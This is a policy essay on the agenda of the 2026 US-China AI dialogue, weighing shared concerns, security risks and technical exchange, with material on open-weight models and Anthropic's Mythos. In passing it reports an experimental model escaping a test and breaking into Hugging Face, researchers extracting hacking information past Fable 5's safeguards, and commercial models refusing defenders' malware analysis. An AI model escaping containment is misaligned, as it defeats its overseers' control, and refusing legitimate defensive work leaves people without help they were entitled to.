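# What an official US-China dialogue on AI should focus on: shared concerns, security risks or technical exchange

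## The official dialogue and the dispute over its agenda

The US-China dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) is a series of talks between the two governments about the technology's dangers and uses. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open it. Officials held the first talks in September, and that month the two governments announced a name for the dialogue, a time for the next exchange and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have not published an agenda. Officials and outside experts have proposed several, based on different ideas of what such talks can achieve.

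### Official talks and private talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Because the delegates act for their states, they can promise a notification or a follow-up meeting and commit other agencies at home, but they rarely say anything their superiors have not cleared. Track 2 talks bring together private experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers, who can try out ideas and admit doubts but cannot make binding commitments. Track 1.5 talks mix the two groups, usually with serving officials attending in a personal capacity.

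A Track 2 meeting in October 2025 ended with a consensus text, which the non-profit National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) has published. Both delegations accepted that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone, but the text did not require either government to act. The last official talks on AI before 2026, held in Geneva in May 2024, led later that year to an agreement between the governments to keep human control over nuclear weapons. The two sides then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter.

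### From Beijing to Shenzhen

On 14 May, the second day of Trump's three-day visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The worry arose because Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had recently exposed major security flaws in software. Banks were hurrying to repair their systems, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a tool to attack the financial system. Bessent doubted that there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, and he said the United States would put its own practices and values into the work and then "roll those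 out to the world".

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, formally announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had at that point confirmed it only informally, through remarks by Trump and Bessent.

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after eighteen. In July, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides would meet before Xi visited the United States. On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming talks as the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI.

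On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade negotiations, at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The talks lasted about eight hours and covered trade and investment as well as AI. *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP carried by eNCA, named two other senior participants, Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang, both trade officials. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave most of its short readout to trade and said the two sides had also discussed "issues related to AI".

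Four days later, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed that the eighth round of trade consultations had included the first AI dialogue, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In its explanation of the round's results, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), the ministry said that He Lifeng and Bessent would lead the AI dialogue for their countries, within the existing mechanism for trade consultations. It listed AI seventh of ten items, between financial services and an extension of the tariff truce.

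After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government issued its own account of what the presidents had agreed. The Chinese list of eight results places the AI dialogue between cooperation against narcotics and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. A planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries is separate from the eight results, which suggests that the governments intend to handle military emergencies outside the AI dialogue. The Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), found no major breakthrough in the summit but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last.

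In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave a fuller American account of the dialogue's purpose. Reuters reported the speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected each side to show the other how it checks advanced models before release and how it keeps human judgment "firmly in command". He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but added that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

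The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They had an hour, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC News that both leaders saw guardrails, at least at a minimal level, as a good thing. Asked what a minimal level meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. (Reuters reported the exchange, and a Danish newspaper carried it in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).)

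As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that the round promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date. A week later, a picture caption in Caixin's opinion column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next", 2026) still gave the time only as November. The lack of a report is weak evidence that no round took place, since officials may have met without announcing it or may choose to count the Shenzhen conversation. But the Board of Trade, which belongs to the same consultation mechanism, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry made that public within a week. A substantial AI round would probably have been made public too. The presidents are next expected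 to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What each government has said it wants

The closest thing the dialogue has to a founding text is a short passage that exists in two versions. The American version appears in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), issued late on 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese version, dated 26 September, is the seventh point of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

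| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Elsewhere the word usually means machines that far exceed human ability, and a reader who takes the American title in that sense will expect a much narrower dialogue than the one the governments announced. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government's own texts do not support this. The Foreign Ministry wrote "AI" in English, and Xinhua's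 *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) uses the ordinary Chinese term, *rengong zhineng*. The difference has had no practical effect so far, but it shows that each government described the same agreement in its own way for its own public. An agenda would have to remain workable when each government did the same with it.

Both versions use the phrase "risks and benefits", which excludes almost nothing. "Risks" could mean a faulty chatbot or a nuclear crisis. "Benefits" could mean joint work on medicine, but it could also let the Chinese side raise access to American chips. Chinese officials have emphasized benefits more than Bessent has. Guo spoke in May of promoting both the development and the governance of AI, and two days after the Washington statements the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important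 pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The American side has said more about particular topics, nearly all of it through Bessent, and its list has changed. In May the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. In November it was checks before release and human authority over major decisions, together with the incident channel. Non-state actors do not appear in the Reuters account of the November speech, and it is hard to tell whether Bessent has dropped that aim or just did not repeat it. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither of the new work areas.

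Chinese officials have mostly spoken in general terms. Before the May summit Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and for checking the brakes before setting off. The most specific list comes from one step outside the government. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, spoke to someone close to the Chinese negotiators after the September round and published the result as Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Time in September had been very short, this person said, so the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. The account then set out three possible directions:

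- a common way to classify and grade AI risks, beginning with what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot readily stop it);
- rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and what follows if a government fails to report;
- a broader framework for AI governance, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

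Human control is the only theme that both Xi and Bessent have named, and they may mean somewhat different things by it. Bessent spoke of human judgment in command, which could refer to who approves a decision. Xi's phrase also fits the fear that a system might escape its operators' control.

Translation adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for threats from hostile people. When a Chinese official warns of AI *anquan* risks, the translator has to pick one. The official could mean an accident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, misuse, such as a criminal gang using a model to attack banks, or a military danger, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The official could also mean a political danger. *Zhengzhi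 anquan*, "political security", is a standard term in Chinese policy for protecting the rule of the Communist Party, and in that sense AI-made content that stirs up unrest is also an *anquan* problem.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", so two delegations could agree to discuss "AI security risks" and prepare for different topics. According to AI Safety in China's English summary, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two countries to exchange reports of "safety" incidents, and in the same argument warns that AI "security" must not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. This ambiguity makes Yuyuan Tantian's first direction, settling what a major risk is before anything else, look less like a delaying tactic.

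### Three agendas and what they compete for

Three answers recur in the debate over what the dialogue should focus on. They are easy to mistake for rival lists of topics.

Under the **shared-concerns agenda**, the dialogue would take up only matters that both governments already say worry them, and leave the rest for later or for other forums. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing comes close to this view. Writing just before the May summit, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and asked for "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared".

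The **security-risk agenda** is defined by its subject, the gravest dangers of AI. Its supporters want the dialogue to address these in depth, including those on which the two sides disagree. The dangers include loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on red lines instead, meaning uses that both would declare unacceptable. Before the September round, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the delegations to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and so help keep AI under human control. The title of its paper, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), goes further by raising the speed of AI development.

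Under the **technical-exchange agenda**, government and laboratory experts would meet mainly to compare methods for testing AI models and securing them against theft and misuse. This agenda defines the format of the talks, and which dangers the experts test for is secondary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, has suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

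One meeting can follow the shared-concerns rule, address a grave security risk and take the form of a technical exchange. For example, both governments might say they fear that criminals will use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to find and exploit flaws in banking software. Specialists from each side could then spend a day comparing how they measure a model's skill at such attacks. Most actual proposals combine these elements. Xiao's narrow areas include technical exchanges on safety evaluation and exercises on AI-related risks. Cai wants the two sides to swap evaluation methods and discuss nuclear red lines, on condition that China is not "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone has defined. In May, Bessent spoke of rolling out American practices to the world, which is more or less what Cai rules out.

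The agendas conflict over dangers that only one government acknowledges. The shared-concerns rule would exclude such a danger until the other government acknowledged it too. Those who put security risks first would give it higher priority because of the disagreement, since a government that does not see a danger will not guard against it. A technical format also limits the dialogue, because engineers can compare tests but have no authority to promise that their government will keep AI out of a weapons system.

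These conflicts matter more because the dialogue has limited time. The only round on public record also covered trade and investment, and the presidents had one hour in Shenzhen to discuss everything between the two countries. Agreeing on grades of risk alone could take a day that the delegations could otherwise use to discuss testing methods.

The dialogue also has few seats. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch in Geneva in 2024, when the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. A Treasury Secretary and a vice-premier for trade are now in charge, so the seats go by default to economic officials. They may be enough for finding common concerns, which is ordinary diplomatic work. Setting red lines for nuclear command would need people from the defence ministries, and comparing tests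 would need the people who run them, many of whom work for private companies.

The three camps would also judge the September result differently. Those who favour starting from shared concerns can call it a success, because two governments that had not formally discussed AI risks for two years agreed on a subject, a month and a channel. Those who want to focus on the gravest risks would object that it produced no limit on any dangerous use, and that neither government has said publicly what counts as a serious incident. Advocates of technical exchange would ask whether any of the participants in New York had ever tested a model, since all those AFP named were economic or trade officials.

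## The case for starting from shared concerns

Supporters of starting from shared concerns point to how little the two governments trust each other. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao describes "a profound deficit of trust" in which officials read even the other side's precautions as strategic moves. A sweeping agreement would need trust at the outset, because each government would be giving something up in reliance on the other's promises. Governments give up very little by guarding against dangers they already fear, so they can begin that work while relations are bad. Xiao expects experts who get used to each other to slowly build a minimum of trust, "enough to manage risks, even if broader political differences remain".

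Sun, in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, calls cooperation on shared concerns "functional rather than ideological". The two countries need not agree on values or return to the broad engagement of earlier years. Sun asks only for "some degree of parallel action", arguing that certain risks cannot be managed unless both countries act. In parallel action, each country adopts a safety measure for its own reasons and tells the other, without making the measure part of a bargain.

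Even enemies share some interests. Xiao points out that an AI malfunction can look like an attack, and that AI works so fast that officials may have little time to find out which it is. Neither government gains from a crisis caused by a software fault. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), Yao Xu and three colleagues at Fudan University found similar reasoning among American moderates, who hold that both countries want to keep AI tools away from terrorists and criminal networks, and that a practical need to control the risk is enough for them to cooperate.

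Domestic politics is another reason to start from shared concerns. According to Xiao, talk of an AI race makes it hard for any official to propose cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage. Such talk is common in Washington. Seth (2026) reported in June that Bessent had described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI. A month earlier, according to Geopolitechs, Trump had told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks, the Republican James Lankford supported them and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, thought they would probably involve theft of intellectual property. An opening agenda about criminals with hacking tools is harder for a critic like Blumenthal to attack than one that asks American laboratories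 to accept limits.

Officials in Beijing need political cover too. Kyle Chan said at a Brookings event in October that even a dialogue that looks limited at first gives people in China a "green light from the top" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Without that signal, Chinese specialists have reason to be careful about what they discuss with Americans.

The record only partly supports this political argument. The 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was the sort of early, uncontroversial step that Xiao and Chan have in mind. The leaders' consensus did survive Trump's return to office, as Yao and colleagues stress, but it did not keep the talks going.

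Supporters also argue that neither government has to accept the other's definition of risk. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander made this point for Brookings in July, using the nuclear statement as their example. Each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control, for its own or perhaps similar reasons. The negotiators settled when and where to announce the policy, and neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. The same could hold for cyberattacks. If American officials mainly feared the collapse of a bank and Chinese officials mainly feared the public panic that would follow, both would still want to know whether a model could break into the bank's computers. The two governments would need a shared definition, however, for any measure that requires a common threshold, such as an obligation to report incidents.

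### Narrow and wide versions

The best-known Chinese statements of this case come from three university scholars. AI Safety in China cautions that their views are not official policy, although they help shape domestic debate. The scholars differ considerably over how much the dialogue should cover.

Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, supports the narrow version of this case. She proposes exchanges on testing, exercises built around system failures, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. At a forum in Shanghai, she named three domains in which the risks are global: cybersecurity, biosecurity and misuse by non-state actors (Xiao, 2026, *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*). In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026)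 explains this choice by arguing that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier, speeds up the search for software flaws, and may give small groups biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. She writes that neither country benefits from such a future.

That last point works as a test for what belongs on the agenda. Export controls fail it, because one side's loss may be the other's gain. But the limits of the narrow version are unclear. In the same article, Xiao suggests confidence-building measures for military AI, where each side may well see an advantage in keeping the other uncertain.

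Sun (2026), from the same Tsinghua centre, offers a much longer list in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The list begins with dangers that cross borders, including loss of control, AI-assisted biological harm, terrorist use and deepfakes. Sun hopes that approaching AI through these risks will turn technological competitors into "co-risk bearers". The list also covers unemployment caused by automation, retraining for workers, weather and disaster forecasting, early warning of epidemics, farming, basic education and conflict mediation. It ends with ethics and law, including how people should define human identity as machines become more autonomous. Sun is more cautious about military matters and wants the governments to build on principles they already share before starting substantive military talks.

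Xiao and Sun use "shared" in different senses. Xiao's examples are mostly dangers that a country cannot keep out through its own precautions. If a group uses a model to design a pathogen, the disease can reach both countries wherever the group is. Many of Sun's later topics are problems that both countries happen to have. When a clerk in Ohio loses a job to AI, nobody in Sichuan is harmed. The two governments could usefully compare their retraining schemes, but each could manage without the other. The case for cooperation without trust is therefore strong for dangers that can spread between the countries, but rather weak for problems like job loss.

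Cai, of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, is more concerned with the terms of cooperation than with its topics. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, sets three conditions:

- **Reciprocity.** The two sides can exchange views on risk grades, incident reports and methods of testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. China could support compatible test formats and common terms. It could not accept one country's test results as an international standard, or safety checks that serve as a pretext for inspecting model weights, training data or core engineering.
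- **Boundaries.** Cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, protection of infrastructure and nuclear command are all proper subjects. Cai's warning against using security as an excuse for restrictions also covers cloud services and the movement of researchers.
- **Openness.** Poorer countries should help to write the rules, through the United Nations and groupings such as BRICS, and should get help with computing power, data and training.

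Although Cai does not speak for the government, two of her conditions resemble what it later said. In September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described relations with the United States in terms of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and called for the UN to be the main channel of AI governance, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). The resemblance suggests that an American delegation would hear something similar from Chinese officials. It does not show that Cai was relaying instructions in May, because these are stock phrases of Chinese diplomacy.

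A dialogue between two governments cannot be open to the Global South. Yao and colleagues would therefore use the bilateral channel for crisis communication, misuse and emergencies, and leave the wider sharing of AI's benefits to multilateral bodies. If Cai accepted that division, her third condition would take up little of the dialogue's time.

### The American version

American supporters of this approach tend to favour a short list of topics. A week before the May summit, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged the presidents to restart official talks without trying to negotiate specific outcomes. MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Schonander is a former American diplomat. They wanted the two countries to look for common ground on keeping AI from helping anyone acquire biological or chemical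 weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

MacCarthy and Schonander appeal to American self-interest. Borrowing an example from S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, they argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would disrupt the world economy about as badly as the COVID pandemic did, so even an American government that did not care about China at all would have reason to help prevent it. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data during the Cold War, though they concede that the analogy is incomplete.

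By July they had added a third kind of risk, serious failures of reliability. Their examples, in an article for Brookings, were defective code and mistaken recommendations that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. They also said the dialogue should leave out chip export controls, Chinese access to the most capable American models, and pressure on China over open models. They belong partly to the technical-exchange camp because they want technical experts to do most of the talking, but they choose their topics by the shared-concerns rule.

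Bessent used the same vocabulary shortly before the September round, when he said the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a split between the two countries' systems (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He expected the talks to cover both open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and closed models, which stay on their developers' computers.

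### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

Keeping the most dangerous models from non-state actors should pass the test if any concern does. Bessent made it the purpose of the talks in May. In late September he still mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic, according to Anadolu Agency. Xi called in a July speech for monitoring and emergency systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute. Both governments could sign a statement that terrorists and criminal gangs should not have such models.

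That sentence is harder to carry out. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can check who its customers are, refuse a request or cut someone off. Anthropic used that power in April, when it withheld Mythos from the public and let selected organizations use it to repair their software. By July about 150 organizations in 15 countries were taking part, according to Brookings, and none of them was Chinese. The developer of an open-weight model loses this power on release. Hall explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that users can change the model and strip out its safeguards, and that the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. The obvious remedy is therefore to act before release, by agreeing not to publish the weights of any model above a certain level of danger.

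Such a rule would apply equally to both countries but affect Chinese developers more. Most of the leading ones would have to change how they do business, while OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on much as before because they already keep their most powerful models closed. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use many companies' models. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight.

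*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how open release has brought Chinese companies users abroad, investors and talented staff. Open release also helps them cope with a chip shortage that makes it hard to serve customers while training the next model. A company that publishes its weights can let others supply the computers to run the model. If it had to keep the model closed, it would need chips to serve every customer, and American export controls limit how many it can buy. A rule restricting open release would therefore make the export controls more damaging to these companies.

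MacCarthy and Schonander advise against asking China to limit open models. They wrote for Brookings that Chinese officials would see the request as a "backdoor way" to hold back their country's AI industry. It would also be awkward for Washington, which has no such limits at home and praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its July 2025 AI plan. The request would breach Cai's second condition too, since she lists open-source models among the things to protect. Chinese suspicion has probably grown since she wrote that in May. By August, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) was citing reports that the Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models.

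Restrictions on open-weight models would also hurt some Americans. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned against "premature restrictions" on these models, according to Su (2026), *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an approving report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. People who defend computer systems use open models too. When an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test last summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall writes that these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

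The remedy that would suit China is access to Mythos, which could help Chinese banks and power companies find their own weak points sooner. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who considers such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. Both governments want the same result, but each has a readily available remedy that the other will not accept.

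A shared concern establishes what the two sides want, but not which of them will make concessions to get it. Even the wording of a concern can suggest that one side should make them. According to Yao and colleagues, The Wall Street Journal reported before the May summit that the governments were considering three risks, including large attacks by non-state actors using *open-source* frontier models. Accepting that wording would bring a Chinese negotiator closer to discussing limits on Chinese companies. Bessent's September wording avoids this problem by covering both open and closed models.

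Some remedies do spread the burden more evenly. Nobody yet knows how to keep safeguards working once users can alter a model, and MacCarthy and Schonander think researchers from both countries should work on this together. Each government could also test its own companies' models before release, or tell the other how criminals have been using them. All of these are weaker than a limit on releases, because a gang could still download the strongest open model available and remove any safeguards.

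China may also restrict open releases for reasons of its own. Webster is sure that the government could stop them, and thinks growing cyber threats to Chinese interests might persuade it to. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that China might "make the same calculation as the US" once open models become as dangerous as Mythos. That would be fully parallel action, and the dialogue could help by giving Chinese officials better evidence of what the models can do. American pressure to restrict releases might delay the decision by making it look like a concession.

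### Thin agreements and crowded agendas

Critics say this approach narrows the talks to what the more reluctant government will discuss, because either one can keep a topic out by declining to share the concern. According to Yao and colleagues, analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, see technology talks with China as having much process and little substance. Others, at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspect that China wants talks to buy time while it catches up. The 2024 Geneva meeting gives the critics some evidence, since it produced no joint statement, project or new rules, as Geopolitechs notes. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks to pursue more ambitious agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

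The phrase "lowest common denominator" conflates what the governments discuss with what they promise. The shared subjects are serious, since engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids would be near the top of most lists of AI dangers, including those of people who reject the shared-concerns rule. But the promises are modest, as MacCarthy and Schonander admit. They think red lines and limits on releases might come eventually, after a gradual process has restored some trust.

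Several Americans who know such talks well doubt that more is possible now. Asked at the October event whether arms control was a suitable model for AI, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no," China Daily reported. He cited differing perceptions of risk and a lack of the data that arms control negotiations need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought the best near-term result would be somewhere between cooperation and unbridled competition. He hoped the November round would make the talks a regular, structured dialogue and give the two sides a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents.

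This reply is fair for the first year or two but less convincing about what comes after. Xiao, Sun and Cai all expect modest steps to lead to larger ones, but none offers a date or a test for moving on. A government that preferred talking to restraint could stay on the first step indefinitely and call the delay trust-building. The hawks suspect China of this, and a Chinese critic could suspect the same of an American government reluctant to slow its own companies. A fixed date for reviewing the list of topics would answer part of the objection.

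Another objection to the wide version is that it crowds out urgent matters. In South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Governments can easily agree on a broad topic without discussing anything specific under it. Long lists also hide differences in urgency. A commentary in Beijing Review (2026) lists model hallucinations, data breaches, algorithmic bias and malicious use together, although a cyberattack on a hospital needs negotiators' attention more urgently than a biased hiring tool.

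Sun's article largely answers this objection. Sun puts cross-border risks first and would place many of the climate, health and farming projects within existing United Nations frameworks, so they need not take up the dialogue's time. Sun also hopes that visible benefits will improve relations a little, which could make the harder subjects easier to raise. Such benefits have some appeal in Washington too. In the Fox News interview in which Trump doubted that competitors could agree on guardrails, he also talked about AI finding new cures, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs. Sun's answer holds as long as other bodies take on the later topics. If the dialogue has to cover everything, the chair should at least follow Sun's order, so that farming rather than biosecurity is postponed to the next round when time runs out.

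## The case for concentrating on the gravest security risks

Those who want the talks to focus on security risks would leave farming off the agenda, because ministers have little time and AI models keep improving between rounds. McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the models' hacking ability doubles every four months. If so, the models officials discussed in New York were about twice as good at hacking as the ones that had alarmed them in May.

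The harms could also cross borders faster than diplomats could react. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that people can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether its developers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. If all of one country's models refuse to help a would-be poisoner but an equally strong model from the other country complies, the first country's precautions achieve little. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, wrote in May that only the United States and China have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective rules, according to AI Safety in China.

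Only a government can make some of the necessary promises, such as a limit on how its navy uses drones or an order to its intelligence services to stay out of another country's power grid. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency, the main American electronic intelligence service, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. American officials accuse China of planting malicious software in American power, water and transport systems. China-US Focus reports that Timothy Haugh, then the agency's director, said Chinese-linked hackers were looking for ways to disrupt foreign military intervention in a conflict involving China.

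Before the May summit, the US and Chinese governments considered a broad security agenda that included unexpected model behaviour and autonomous military systems as well as misuse by non-state actors, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*.

### Mythos and attacks on critical infrastructure

Attackers often break into banks and power companies through software flaws that the companies do not know about. Finding such flaws used to take skilled people a long time, which limited the number of attacks. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would withhold its Mythos model from the public and started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organizations used the model to search important software for flaws.

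Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of an earlier version, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. People could no longer check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them, and until they caught up, an attacker with a similar model would have many unrepaired flaws to exploit. Singapore's national cyber agency asked the boards of companies that run critical systems to reassess their defences, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

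On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organizations, which would have brought the total to around 200 if all of them qualified. Brookings counted only 150 in July. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese researchers tend to argue that they cannot properly assess a system's safety without access to it, while people in Washington can easily take such requests as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

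The American government then cut its own allies off from Anthropic's models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Researchers at Amazon still got information from it about how to conduct a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic replied that other capable models could have found the same vulnerability. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and within a day Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. The order also blocked the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered the European Union earlier that month, after weeks of negotiation.

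On 26 June, the government let about 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, Quartz (2026) reported. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it no longer needed an export licence. The letter, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covers "the Mythos or Fable models" without distinction. So when Brookings wrote in mid-July that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users, it was probably describing who had access in practice. By 2 July, Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide again, but Mythos 5 was not. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to more organizations, including foreign partners.

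Brookings calls the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. For two months, a private company had chosen which countries' banks could first use its tool to look for their own weaknesses. Then a single American order cut off almost everyone's access. Chinese officials could see how little influence they had over either decision, while American officials could expect a Chinese company to build a similar tool before long.

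A cyber agreement could target criminals or the two states' own behaviour, and criminals would be easier to address. Before the September round, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed attacks and had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. The Center for American Progress thought self-policing was not enough after last summer's incidents. The governments could go further and require developers to give defenders time to repair their systems before releasing a dangerous model, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

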